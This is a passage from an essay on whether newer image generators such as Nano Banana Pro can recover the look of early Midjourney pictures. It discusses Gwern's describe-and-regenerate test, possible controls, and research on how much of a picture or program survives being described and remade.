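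All seven prompts in the essay contain a phrase of this kind. Four name a museum or an auction house, and all four new pictures included the institution or its name. The other three end with "trending on ArtStation". Commenters on Hacker News argued that these phrases relied on a quirk of the old models, which blended all the words of a prompt together. Adding "British Museum" therefore made a picture more like the images captioned with those words, many of which were fine art. Nano Banana Pro treats the phrase as an instruction about what to show, so the prompts Borretti reused had a different effect on the new model.

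One commenter guessed that this came from training in which a second model checks the picture against each part of the prompt. At least one company trains its model this way. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe breaking each prompt into requirements that a model can verify and rewarding pictures that meet them. Such a reward encourages the model to put a museum in the picture if the prompt mentions one.

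Only two of the new pictures came from prompts without these phrases. For one, Borretti removed "trending on ArtStation" from the futurist prompt. His caption describes the result as intersecting circles in red, gold and yellow with "thick impasto" (paint laid on so heavily that the strokes stand out). For the other, he retried a prompt for an alley in the Kowloon Walled City, a crowded former settlement in Hong Kong, as painted by Eugène Boudin. This time he asked for a coarse, vague and mysterious picture. He called the result "somewhat better" but still drab. A commenter replied that he had asked for a dystopian place and never mentioned colour.

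The comparison may also favour the old pictures because Borretti had collected the best of them in an earlier post, whereas the essay shows nine from Nano Banana Pro. If each model made something equally striking once in 30 tries, the chance of seeing nothing striking in nine pictures would be $(29/30)^9$, or 74 per cent, so the new model could easily lose every comparison without being any worse. Luck doesn't explain the museums, though, and it poorly explains the recurring muted colours. Other people have noticed similar changes elsewhere. Midlibrary's *Midjourney V6 in depth review* praises the growing detail of each new Midjourney model but finds that textures were lost.

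### Gwern's proposal

In the Hacker News discussion, one user wanted someone to fix the prompts and beat the pictures of 2022. Gwern replied with the GPT-3 users' saying about what sampling can prove, and proposed asking Nano Banana Pro or ChatGPT's image generator to describe the old pictures and then generate new ones from the descriptions. Both can do this because they work with language models. If this recovers the old pictures, Gwern wrote, "it was just a prompting issue". If it doesn't, the failure "points to mode-collapse" as the biggest problem. Gwern suspected the training that developers use to make pictures more attractive, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

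The model's own description is a sensible prompt. When a person's prompt fails, a better one might still have worked. But developers train image generators largely on captions written by other models, so a model's caption should be closer to the wording that works. Lee and colleagues, who trained Krea 2 mostly on long captions of this kind, report that detailed prompts reliably give better pictures but that users rarely write anything like the training captions.

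Gwern gave only the outline. A full run on the futurist picture could go as follows:

1. Decide what counts as recovery before generating anything. Borretti's complaint was not about the position of each shape, so the criteria might be abstract shapes in red and gold, a dark blue background, and colours as bright as those in the original.
2. Show the old picture to Nano Banana Pro without its title or prompt, and ask for a description detailed enough for a painter to work from.
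3. Start a new conversation and generate from the description alone. If the old picture is still in the conversation, the model can copy it.
4. Collect five descriptions and make ten pictures from each. Make another 50 pictures from the original prompt for comparison.
5. Shuffle the 100 pictures and have people who don't know which prompt produced which picture judge them against the criteria.

Borretti's caption for the old picture is "Red and gold abstract shapes on a dark blue background." As a prompt, this could equally describe a rug or a screensaver. It doesn't mention paint or the brightness that he liked. If Nano Banana Pro produced a flat graphic, the result would still fit the prompt. A usable prompt would need to describe how the shapes overlap, how sharp their edges are and how the paint lies on the canvas.

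Borretti's second attempt at this picture could support either side unless the criteria are fixed in advance. It produced red and gold circles in thick paint, fairly close to the old picture in colour. Someone who counted colour and abstract shapes might call that a recovery, but Borretti called it "Meh".

If none of the 50 pictures from the descriptions passes, the upper limit on the pass rate is about 6 per cent by the rule of 3/n, where n is the number of pictures, provided the pictures are independent. Ten pictures from one description aren't fully independent, because they share any mistakes in that description.

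### What a failure could mean

There are good reasons to suspect preference training. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored about 10,000 real paintings with HPSv3, a reward model that developers use to estimate how much people will like a picture. The paintings averaged 5.9, while polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.2. A generator trained to score highly on HPSv3 will tend to move away from pictures like these. Developers were still using rewards for attractiveness in 2026. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one that favours balanced composition and realistic lighting, with a separate reward for attractive faces, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes one for composition, lighting and colour harmony. Neither report concerns a Google model.

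But a model could also fail the test because it never learned the look. Developers often filter their training pictures with programs that score quality, and Lee and colleagues warn that such programs may reject a deliberately blurry picture. For the first stage of training Krea 2, they removed AI-generated pictures, which would include the output of Midjourney v2, and pictures that captioning models consistently failed to describe properly. When a model is trained on data like this, pictures that are hard to describe will often also be missing from its training, so a failed test would have two causes at once.

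The description may also be poor. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) notes that text can hardly capture everything in a picture, and the qualities Borretti admired are especially hard to put into words. In one Midjourney picture he praised, of a woman surrounded by flames, he couldn't tell whether a shape was a minotaur or a flower, or whether the woman held a crucifix or a dagger. Calling the shape a flower would lose the ambiguity he liked, but an ambiguous shape is quite an unusual thing to request, and captions in the generator's training data may seldom have described one.

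Descriptions can be wrong as well as incomplete. Midjourney has a tool that turns a picture into four suggested prompts, and Midjourney's *Describe* page warns that these "won't precisely copy your image" and change each time. In a discussion on Why Try AI, a newsletter about AI tools, the writer says he uploaded a photograph of himself and the tool wrongly named him as Neil Cherkis and, on a second try, as Timur Khvoronov.

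The same writer reports that when Midjourney launched the tool, it stressed that the describer and the generator are separate models. The describer may therefore use words that the generator doesn't respond to. Prompt FAQs, a guide for users, says the describer can't "speak Midjourney". Gwern's argument is much weaker when the description comes from a separate model. Nano Banana Pro is a better candidate, since Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the company's image models as "built on Gemini", its language model. But a shared origin doesn't guarantee that the system can draw everything it can describe.

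Some products also rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to do this for Krea 2 and found that such rewriters can settle on "a single safe, high-reward house style". They had to reward variety throughout training to prevent this. If the reasoning step in Nano Banana Pro also settled on one style, the product's pictures would look alike even though the image model could still draw varied ones. The collapse would be in the text that the reasoning step produces, so retraining the image model would not fix it.

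Some invented numbers show how much a failure can establish. Suppose that a bad original prompt, mode collapse and a real lack of ability are equally likely at the start. If the prompt was to blame, the test should usually succeed, but descriptions lose information, so let it fail 30 per cent of the time. Let it fail 90 per cent of the time under mode collapse and 95 per cent under a real lack. The equal starting probabilities cancel, and Bayes' theorem gives

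$$P(\text{collapse} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.90}{0.30 + 0.90 + 0.95} \approx 0.42$$

The probability of a real lack becomes 44 per cent, and that of a bad prompt falls from 33 to 14 per cent. The failure is decent evidence against a bad prompt, but it barely helps distinguish mode collapse from a real lack. Different numbers would change these percentages, but as long as mode collapse and a real lack both make failure nearly certain, a failure is only weak evidence for one over the other.

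### What a success could mean

A success would show that Nano Banana Pro can draw the old look when the prompt spells it out. Borretti also wanted the model to invent things, as Midjourney v2 did when it produced a floating island and a cobalt landscape he had not thought of from a short prompt. A prompt that describes the finished picture already includes both, so Nano Banana Pro doesn't have to invent them. Blaming the original prompt would be correct in a narrow sense, but no user could have written the better one without first seeing the picture.

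A very detailed description can supply even more of the answer. If it gives the place, size and colour of every shape, any model that can draw coloured shapes will produce something similar, whether or not it has learned anything about futurism. As with GPT-3's prompts, a tester can check for this by trying the same wording on new cases. The tester could keep the part about colour and brushwork and replace the subject with a harbour or a horse. If the new pictures have the same look, the model has an ability that the wording brings out. If the look appears only in the original composition, the description probably contained most of the answer.

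The describe-and-regenerate test can succeed even if the model has mild mode collapse. Preference training may have made the old look rare for ordinary prompts but still recoverable with a long description. Most users would then see the same polished style nearly every time. To detect this, a tester would need to measure how varied the pictures are when the prompt leaves the style open, which the test doesn't do.

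Midjourney v2 may also have had little ability to vary its style. Its maker called it painterly and generally not very coherent, so it might have given a soft, ambiguous picture to someone who wanted a sharp one. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that gives its pictures the same quality whatever the prompt hasn't tried to produce that quality. Borretti may miss a quality that the old model couldn't avoid producing. A new model that can produce it on request could be more able and still please him less.

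### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to run the whole procedure on a picture the new model makes by default. The model can produce such a picture, so if it can't recover this one from its own description, either the descriptions are inadequate or the criteria are too strict. Philosophics' *The Insufficiency of Language Meets Generative AI* reports something close to this with Midjourney 6.1. The writer generated a picture of a young woman in white beside a tree in a snowy birch forest, with a Jack Russell terrier. He had Midjourney describe it, merged the descriptions into one prompt, and generated again. Midjourney put the woman in what he called a wedding gown. He tried to correct the clothes, the snow and the positions over several rounds but never got the original back. When he supplied the original picture along with the text, the woman looked the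 same and the setting mostly matched.

He tested one main picture and judged the results by eye, and he admits that his own command of language may have been the problem. But the picture was in Midjourney's ordinary style, so mode collapse can't explain why he failed to reproduce it. A test that requires the same woman in the same forest will fail with almost any model. The test can only work if it checks for something that a written description can preserve. Researchers have measured how much a description usually preserves, and a fair test would compare how much is lost from the old picture with how much is lost from the default picture.

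Having someone who knows painting describe the look too would check the model's description. One Hacker News commenter suggested naming techniques such as impasto, glaze and pencil shading, as if teaching an artist. If the person's description brings the look back and the model's does not, the model can draw the look but described it badly. The people who write these descriptions should not see the model's images, or they will adjust their wording until it works, which is a different test.

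A tester can also give the model the old picture as a style reference instead of describing the style in words. Lee and colleagues built such a system for Krea 2 because words are sometimes insufficient. They report that one of its most common failures was that objects from the reference leaked into the new picture. The tester should therefore ask for a different subject, since copying the old picture shows very little about whether the model can draw in that style. If Nano Banana Pro can paint a horse in the manner of the futurist picture, it doesn't lack the ability to draw that way, and the difficulty is in getting the style from a written prompt.

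None of these controls can show that preference training caused a failure, because that requires a model that people can run both before and after the training. Guo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with open models, though they used written requests instead of descriptions of old pictures. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as bad lighting. Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from its rewritten version, and another model judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better. For DanceFlux, a version of the open model Flux Dev trained further for attractiveness, the picture made from the rewritten caption was judged the better fit only about 36 per cent of the time.

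The researchers also asked for faces with particular emotions and had a model score how well each face matched. Flux Dev scored 0.51 on angry faces and DanceFlux only 0.27, but DanceFlux scored higher on happy faces, 0.61 to 0.50. DanceFlux is Flux Dev with extra training, so that training is the likely cause, and a general loss of skill would not have improved the happy faces. Flux Dev had probably had some training for attractiveness already, so the full effect of such training may be larger. The pattern was weaker in a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with similar training. It made prettier pictures than its base model when the prompt asked for unattractive ones, but its failure rate, as scored by the judge, was not significantly higher.

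Another result in the same study counts against mode collapse as the explanation for Borretti's pictures. The HPSv3 score of Nano Banana, the predecessor of Nano Banana Pro, dropped by 9.4 points when prompts asked for unattractive pictures. DanceFlux's score dropped by 1.1 points, and no other model's dropped by more than 5.2. Nano Banana could therefore depart from its polished default style when a prompt clearly asked it to. Borretti used the later model, and an unattractive picture is not the same as a mysterious one, but the result makes it more likely that a request for rough or faded pictures would affect Nano Banana Pro's output.

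Krea 2 is a possible subject for the describe-and-regenerate test. Krea has released an early version called Raw, which it describes as diverse and malleable, and a finished version called Turbo. If both received the same descriptions and only Raw recovered the old look, later training would be the most likely reason. But Krea recommends against using Raw to generate pictures, so Raw might fail for lack of polish. Turbo was also distilled, or trained to finish a picture in far fewer steps, which could itself change the look. A better pair would differ only in preference training.

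The table assumes that the tester has fixed the criteria in advance and made enough pictures for the result not to be luck.

| Result | Explanations that fit | What becomes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| The look returns from the model's own description | A bad original prompt; mild mode collapse; a description that supplied what the model would not have invented | That the model can't draw the look; severe mode collapse |
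| The look does not return, and the model can't recover its own default picture either | Poor descriptions; a describer and generator that don't match; criteria that are too strict | Nothing, because the test isn't working |
| The model's description fails, but a person's works | A poor description by the model | That the model can't draw the look |
| All descriptions fail, but the look carries over from a reference picture to a new subject | A look that words don't convey; collapse that affects text prompts or a rewriting step | That the model can't draw the look |
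| Descriptions and reference both fail, but the default picture returns | Severe mode collapse; a real lack | That a better prompt would be enough |
| The same failure, but an open model recovers the look before preference training and not after | Mode collapse from preference training, in that model | That its first training left the look out |
| The same failure, and the open model fails both before and after | A real lack that dates from the first training | That preference training caused the failure |

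The last two rows apply only to the open model. A result from Krea 2 would make the same explanation more plausible for Nano Banana Pro, but Google's training may differ in ways that matter.

### What people have tried so far

No one in the Hacker News discussion ran the test, but several people tried or suggested better prompts. One user argued that Nano Banana Pro needs "extremely long and distinctive prompting" for a particular style, and linked to pictures made with adapted versions of the futurist and Kowloon prompts. These pictures are the most direct evidence that the original wording was at fault. However, there is only one for each prompt, the comment doesn't give the new wording, and Borretti didn't respond in the thread, so we don't know whether they would have satisfied him. Another user was sure that asking for rough brushstrokes, visible canvas and unfinished edges would produce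 the old look, but posted no picture.

Another user reported that Sora, an OpenAI generator, failed to make an impasto picture of a Coca-Cola bottle. The image was glossy and looked like an advertisement rather than paint. The user noticed that even the logo was smooth and guessed that the model had seen it too many times. This is reasonable, since nearly every picture of the bottle in the training data may be an advertisement. An unbranded bottle would have been a better test of whether Sora could render thick paint at all. The failure is also weak evidence about Nano Banana Pro, which produced thick impasto in Borretti's second attempt at the futurist picture.

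As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full run of the describe-and-regenerate test on Nano Banana Pro or any later image model. Reviews and announcements of newer models focus on other qualities. In *Best AI Image Models 2026*, Rebules (2026) reports that 13 production professionals compared models on precision, speed and editing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises faster generation and more exact edits. Midjourney's advertising, at least, has moved closer to what Borretti wanted. According to the guide *AI Image Generation*, the company describes the pictures of V8.2, its default model since July 2026, as "more creative, bold, sophisticated, and edgy".

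Midjourney's users can already do the basic loop in a few clicks. Its describe tool writes four prompts, which are now longer to suit the recent V8.1 model, and one button runs them all. A user could upload the futurist picture of 2022 and see within minutes whether the red and gold come back. But because the describer is separate from the image model and the test has no controls, a dull result would not rule out any explanation, including luck, since four pictures are too few to exclude it.

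## How much of an output survives being described and remade

Gwern's test for Nano Banana Pro depends on how much of a picture a description preserves. Researchers have had outputs described and remade from the descriptions many times, usually to compare models, and their measurements show how much tends to be lost.

### Pictures remade from ordinary descriptions

Cao, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *GenCeption*, based a test on a party game in which players take turns describing a drawing and drawing from the description. A model that can see images receives a picture and instructions to describe it, in under 500 words, well enough for a professional to recreate it. An image generator such as DALL-E makes a new picture from the description alone. The model then describes that picture, and so on for up to five rounds. After each round, a separate neural network converts the new picture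 and the original into lists of numbers. The similarity $s^{(t)}$ for round $t$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for lists with nothing in common. The overall score gives later rounds more weight:

$$\text{GC@}T=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\, s^{(t)}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}$$

OpenAI's GPT-4V did best of the four describers. Averaged over ten kinds of picture, it scored 0.491 for one round, 0.393 for three and 0.335 for five. Working backwards from the formula gives a similarity of about 0.37 in rounds two and three and 0.30 in rounds four and five. By this measure, similarity fell more in the first round than in the next four combined.

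A similarity of 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated pictures, or two pictures made from the same description, would score. Comparing the models that wrote the descriptions is more useful. For artworks, the five-round score was 0.363 with GPT-4V and 0.166 with LLaVA-13B, an open model. Artworks were slightly easier than average for GPT-4V but the hardest category for LLaVA-13B, so much of the loss came from the description.

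Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3-VL described 140 pictures, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana or OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 drew them without seeing the originals. The describer could see each attempt and send corrections, for up to ten turns of at most 200 tokens each. Three AI judges rated the final picture's similarity to the original from 0 to 10. Pictures described by GPT-5.2 scored about a point higher than those described by Qwen3-VL, and changing the describer made more difference than changing the generator. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the only judge that was not also a describer, gave the best pair, GPT-5.2 with Nano Banana, an average of about 7.7.

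Human raters gave lower scores than the AI judges. They rated only the pictures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5, and gave the hard geometry diagrams 4.4 on average, compared with 5.7 to 6.6 from the AI judges. These raters were also co-authors of the study, and they agreed with one another only moderately. A bigger problem for anyone interested in Borretti's pictures is that the set contained charts, diagrams, simple shapes and photographs, but no paintings. The rating scale also treats differences in colour as minor, so a version of the futurist picture with the right shapes and dull colours could have scored 8.

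With corrections, Nano Banana's later attempts tended to be closer to the original, but GPT-Image-1.5's were on average no better or slightly worse. Adding a feedback loop to Gwern's test could therefore lose a look that the first attempt had recovered.

When a remade picture differs from the original, the problem could be the caption or the generator. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proposes grading captions by having a fixed generator draw from them and comparing the drawings with the originals. A bad match counts against the caption under this method, but Gwern's test uses it as evidence about the generator. Both readings can't be right for the same picture, and the only way to choose between them is to change either the caption or the generator while keeping the other fixed, as Hakimov and colleagues did.

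### Descriptions that suit the generator

Most describers learn to write captions as people do, for human readers. In *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, Wei, Liu and colleagues instead trained a describer to write text from which a generator could rebuild the picture. The describer turns a picture into 75 tokens, a diffusion model tries to reconstruct the picture from them, and training adjusts the describer to reduce the error. The generator stays fixed. If the two had been trained together, they could have developed a private code in which words didn't have their usual meanings.

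The resulting text is a jumble of relevant words. One description begins "a photograph closeup dog corgi wearing white hat corgi yellow glasses", and others contain fragments that are not words at all. Wei and colleagues gave the text to Stable Diffusion v2, a generator not used in the training, to remake 30,000 photographs. They measured the result by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. De-Diffusion's text scored 6.43, better than the 8.08 scored by captions written by people.

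The captions written by people were shorter, which explains part of this difference but probably not all of it, because a version of De-Diffusion limited to 15 tokens, about the length of a one-sentence caption, still scored 7.42. FID also doesn't compare each remade picture with its own original, so a set of remade dogs can have the right statistics even if none of them matches the dog in its original picture.

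Something similar happens with text. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues describe teaching language models new words. They froze Google's Gemma-3-4B and trained only the numbers that represent one invented word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced a single very short sentence. Then they asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One suggestion, "lack", looked like a mistake but worked. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer", Gemma replied with a few clipped fragments that named the ingredients and told the reader to repeat. Explicitly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. The synonym also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

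This one striking example doesn't establish a success rate, but together with De-Diffusion it makes a failed description weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. The words that produce a look or style may be ones no sensible describer would choose, so a string of nouns might work where a fluent paragraph about impasto and overlapping circles fails.

A tester who has the generator's weights can search for such text, but this brings back the problem of magic words, since some string of tokens will make a model produce almost anything. Wei and colleagues have a good answer. Their trained describer handled new test pictures in one pass, without a separate search for each, and its text also worked on generators it had not trained with. Text that exploited a quirk of one generator would probably have failed on the others. Nobody outside Google can train a describer this way for Nano Banana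 Pro, but doing so for an open model would make a failed round trip far more convincing.

### How much the description should say

Longer descriptions give better copies. De-Diffusion's FID improved from 9.19 with 5 tokens to 6.43 with 75. In the Image Reconstruction Game, GPT-5.2's final scores with GPT-Image-1.5 rose as its limit increased from 10 to 50 to 200 tokens per turn.

Even the longer descriptions hold little information compared with a picture. De-Diffusion chooses its tokens from about 46,000 possibilities, so a 75-token description can carry at most $75 \times \log_2 46{,}000$, or about 1,160 bits. The raw pixels of one of its small training pictures, at 64 by 64 pixels, take up about 98,000 bits. Many of those bits are redundant, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but the generator still has to fill in a great deal, and it does so with details to which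 it assigns high probability. The remade picture therefore mostly shows the generator's defaults when the description is short, and how well the generator follows instructions when it is long.

A success is weaker evidence of an ability when the description makes success easier. Suppose a tester gives a model the description "an oil painting of overlapping red and gold shapes, in bright colours". Suppose also that a model able to paint in the old style would recover that style 20 per cent of the time, while a model without the ability would do so by luck 1 per cent of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 20. Now suppose the description lists the position, outline and colour of every brushstroke. The able model succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but a model that can only put coloured marks where it is told may succeed 80 per cent of the time, so a success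 multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

Failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability when the description is exhaustive than when it is short. With the short description, even a model that has the ability fails four times in five, so a failure is only weak evidence. With the exhaustive one, a model that has the ability fails 5 per cent of the time and a model that lacks it fails 20 per cent of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by four.

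The numbers are invented, but a tester could estimate the second one in each pair by giving the same description to a model known never to have learned the style. If that model also produces the old look, the description supplied it. A tester can learn more by starting with a short description and lengthening it in fixed steps until the look returns than from a single success at 500 words.

### One round trip and many

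If one round trip is informative, it may seem that a hundred would be more so. They measure something different. Imagine a loop in which every picture is either coarse or polished. In each round, a coarse picture has a 10 per cent chance of coming back polished, and a polished one has a 1 per cent chance of coming back coarse. If the loop starts with a coarse picture, the chance that it is coarse after $n$ rounds is

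$$\frac{0.01}{0.11}+\frac{0.10}{0.11}\,(0.89)^n$$

A loop that starts with a coarse picture has a 90 per cent chance of still having one after one round, 37 per cent after ten, and 9.4 per cent after fifty. A loop that starts with a polished picture has a 9.1 per cent chance of having a coarse one after fifty rounds, so by then the starting picture makes almost no difference. If polished pictures turned coarse 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, one round would still preserve 90 per cent of coarse pictures, but in the long run half of all pictures would be coarse. The first round shows how much the model loses, but the long-run share depends on how often pictures change in each direction, so a model that can remake a coarse picture nine times out of ten may still end up producing polished ones nearly all the time.

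For a study in the journal *Patterns*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau ran loops in which Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, the open model LLaVA described it, and the description became the next prompt. They ran 700 loops for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven temperature settings. The loops drifted to 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, the same thing happened with four other generators and four other describers, and with longer starting prompts. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different motif several hundred rounds later.

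Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents the study as a sign of what generative AI does to culture. The study is much weaker as evidence about ability. Stable Diffusion XL drew the varied pictures at the start of the loops, so the lighthouses at the end can't show that it was unable to draw anything else. Hintze attributes the convergence to the training pictures, which have in common the subjects people like to photograph. That is plausible, but the describer may also contribute. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), which used a similar procedure with GPT-4o and other systems, argues that both steps favour concepts the system strongly associates with one another over what is in the picture. If a describer mentions a lighthouse whenever it is given a picture of a rocky coast, the generator will add one, and the next round will not remove it.

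How far the loop drifts also depends on where it starts. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of a loop that starts from the words "a happy day". The generator has to invent nearly everything, and the next description turns those inventions into requirements. Starting from a picture leaves less to invent, and in the paper's examples, loops that started from pictures stayed close to them. Gwern's test starts from a picture and stops after one round, so it avoids most of this drift.

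*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) explains when the starting point of such a loop stops affecting its later outputs. It treats a loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Some chains are ergodic, meaning they approach the same long-run mixture of states wherever they begin. My coarse-and-polished example would be an ergodic chain.

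The second condition is contraction, in which the pictures vary in fewer ways with each round. Vats and colleagues compare this to Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room*. The composer played a recording of his voice into a room and re-recorded it, repeating the process until only the room's resonant tones remained.

They track local drift, the difference between one round and the next, and cumulative drift, the difference between the current round and the start. When both level off, the loop has settled. This distinction reconciles two other results that seem to conflict. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that the similarity between successive pictures in a describe-and-draw loop was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards, and took this as rapid convergence. Cao and colleagues found that similarity to the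 original kept falling for five rounds. Both can happen in the same loop if the steps are small but all lead away from the original.

Vats and colleagues did not study any loops that used captions. The most similar loop they studied passed each picture's features, as a list of numbers, back to a fixed generator. Their account fits the lighthouses well, but the late jumps between motifs suggest that caption loops may take far more than 100 rounds to lose all trace of their starting point, if they ever do.

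### Programs, and probabilities that should agree

Round trips are easier to score when the output is a computer program. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a language model describe a piece of code in English and then write new code from the description alone. The new code counts as correct if it passes the same tests of what the code does, even if it looks different from the original. The share of attempts that pass is the model's round-trip correctness. Across models, this score correlated closely with results on standard programming benchmarks.

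The surrounding program may reveal what a missing piece should do, so the researchers also replace the description with an empty placeholder and measure how often the model still succeeds. If a model passes 60 per cent of the time with its description and 25 per cent with the placeholder, the description accounts for 35 percentage points. Tests of image generators could use the same control. If the prompt "a painting" sometimes produces red and gold shapes, only successes above that rate should be attributed to a description of them.

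A model could score high without understanding the code, by restating each line in English and then translating it back. A low score doesn't show whether the model failed to describe the code or to rebuild it from the description.

With a language model, probabilities can help to separate the two halves. Let $x$ be a text and $d$ a description of it. If the model's probabilities are coherent, Bayes' theorem requires that

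$$\frac{P(x\mid d)}{P(x)}=\frac{P(d\mid x)}{P(d)}$$

The left side is how much more likely the model is to write this text with the description than without it. The right side is how much more likely the model is to give that description after reading this text than after reading a typical one. The two should be equal.

Suppose a model describes someone's emails as "clear and professional", then uses that description to write emails that sound nothing like the person. The description fits most work emails, so the model is about as likely to give it for other emails as for these, and having it should barely make these emails more likely. The description was poor, and the failure isn't evidence of whether the model could imitate the person. Now suppose the description is "three-word sentences, no greeting, always signs off with a joke", and the model is 1,000 times as likely to say this about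 these emails as about others. If having the description makes the emails only twice as likely, the model can recognise the style but doesn't fully use what it recognises when it writes.

Existing models won't necessarily satisfy the equation, since they learn to describe and to write from different examples, and preference training can change one ability without the other. Developers could train a model to reduce the mismatch, but its descriptions could still be wrong. For example, a model could satisfy the equation while calling every sarcastic email "sincere" and writing sarcastically whenever someone asked for sincerity. The overall probabilities $P(x)$ and $P(d)$ also take some work to estimate.

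### Whose knowledge the description contains

When one model writes a description and another generates from it, knowledge in the result can come from either model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* how this can mislead researchers. They studied verbalizers, language models that receive another model's internal states and describe them in English. Earlier work had tested verbalizers with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the original text. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64 per cent correctly, the same share as the better of two verbalizers. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer read anything from the internal states.

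The researchers then trained a target model on invented facts about invented people, which the verbalizers could not have known. Both verbalizers got every question wrong. The facts may have been missing from the target model's internal states, so in a follow-up with ten or fewer possible answers per question, the researchers also trained a probe on those states. The probe was right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, while the verbalizers again got every question wrong. The internal states therefore contained some information that the verbalizers' descriptions left out.

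A describer that recognises a painter may likewise write "in the style of Rossetti" and leave out the heavy hair and the long neck. The quality of the copy then depends on what the generator has learned about Rossetti, so a bad copy may only mean that it hasn't learned the name. Asking for a description without names would show whether the visible features are enough to remake the picture.

Newer verbalizers are trained to write descriptions from which the original internal state can be rebuilt. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an internal state into English and another turns the English back into an internal state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual reward as $-2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original state and the rebuilt one. The reward is 0 for a perfect copy and about −2 for an unrelated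 state. Because the second model receives only the English text, the first should usually be penalised for inventing details.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that such descriptions contain more than a model can readily get from the text. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to infer several attributes, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English, using 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better with descriptions of a few of its own internal states than with the text itself, which is the comparison Li and colleagues had asked for. But rebuilding a state doesn't require an accurate account of it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. The describer first learns to imitate Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and a summary may be enough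 to identify the right state without explaining what the model is doing with it.

### Models that draw better than they describe

Using the same model to describe and remake an output doesn't ensure that both steps draw on the same knowledge. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw and, in separate conversations, describe nine well-known film posters from memory. Claude Opus 4.1 listed requirements for each poster and graded the results, which the researchers checked by hand. The drawings failed about 6 per cent of the requirements and the descriptions 45 per cent. The description of a *Harry Potter* poster gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added characters who aren't on the poster.

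The researchers reproduced the effect in two open models by teaching them made-up words for colours, shapes, patterns and positions. One of them, Janus-Pro, put shapes in the right place in about 97 per cent of its pictures, but scored below the 25 per cent expected by chance when asked which position a word meant. The models also drew combinations of words that they hadn't seen in training, so they had not just memorised whole pictures.

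In Gwern's test, the model has access to the picture while describing it, which should prevent many of these mistakes. But the made-up words suggest that a generator may also reliably produce a look in response to a label without connecting that look to a plain description of its features. Phrases like "trending on ArtStation" may have worked this way for Midjourney v2. A description of what is visible would omit such a label, so the model would fail the test even though it had the ability.

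Describers may also miss fine distinctions. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but did so only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

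West and colleagues also report a gap for pictures, but Midjourney drew them and other systems, such as CLIP and Bard, answered the questions, so the result doesn't show that any one model failed to understand its own work. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models are much better at describing pictures. More recent tests have one model do both jobs. *UniCorn* (2026) introduces UniCycle, a test with 1,401 items in which a model draws a picture from instructions and then answers questions about it. Because UniCycle starts from text, it can't show whether a model would recover a picture that somebody else supplied.

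West and colleagues' multiple-choice method would be a useful check before Gwern's test. The tester could give the model its own description of the futurist picture, the original, and several copies altered only in colour or brushwork. If the model can't match the description to the original, the description probably leaves out too much of the picture's look for the generator to recreate it.

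## Controlled experiments with abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Nobody outside Google knows exactly what Nano Banana Pro was trained on, so a tester who can't get a certain look out of it has no independent way to check whether the ability is there. Researchers who train their own model are better able to check, because they choose what goes into the training and can then compare different ways of asking for the result.

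### Small blue circles

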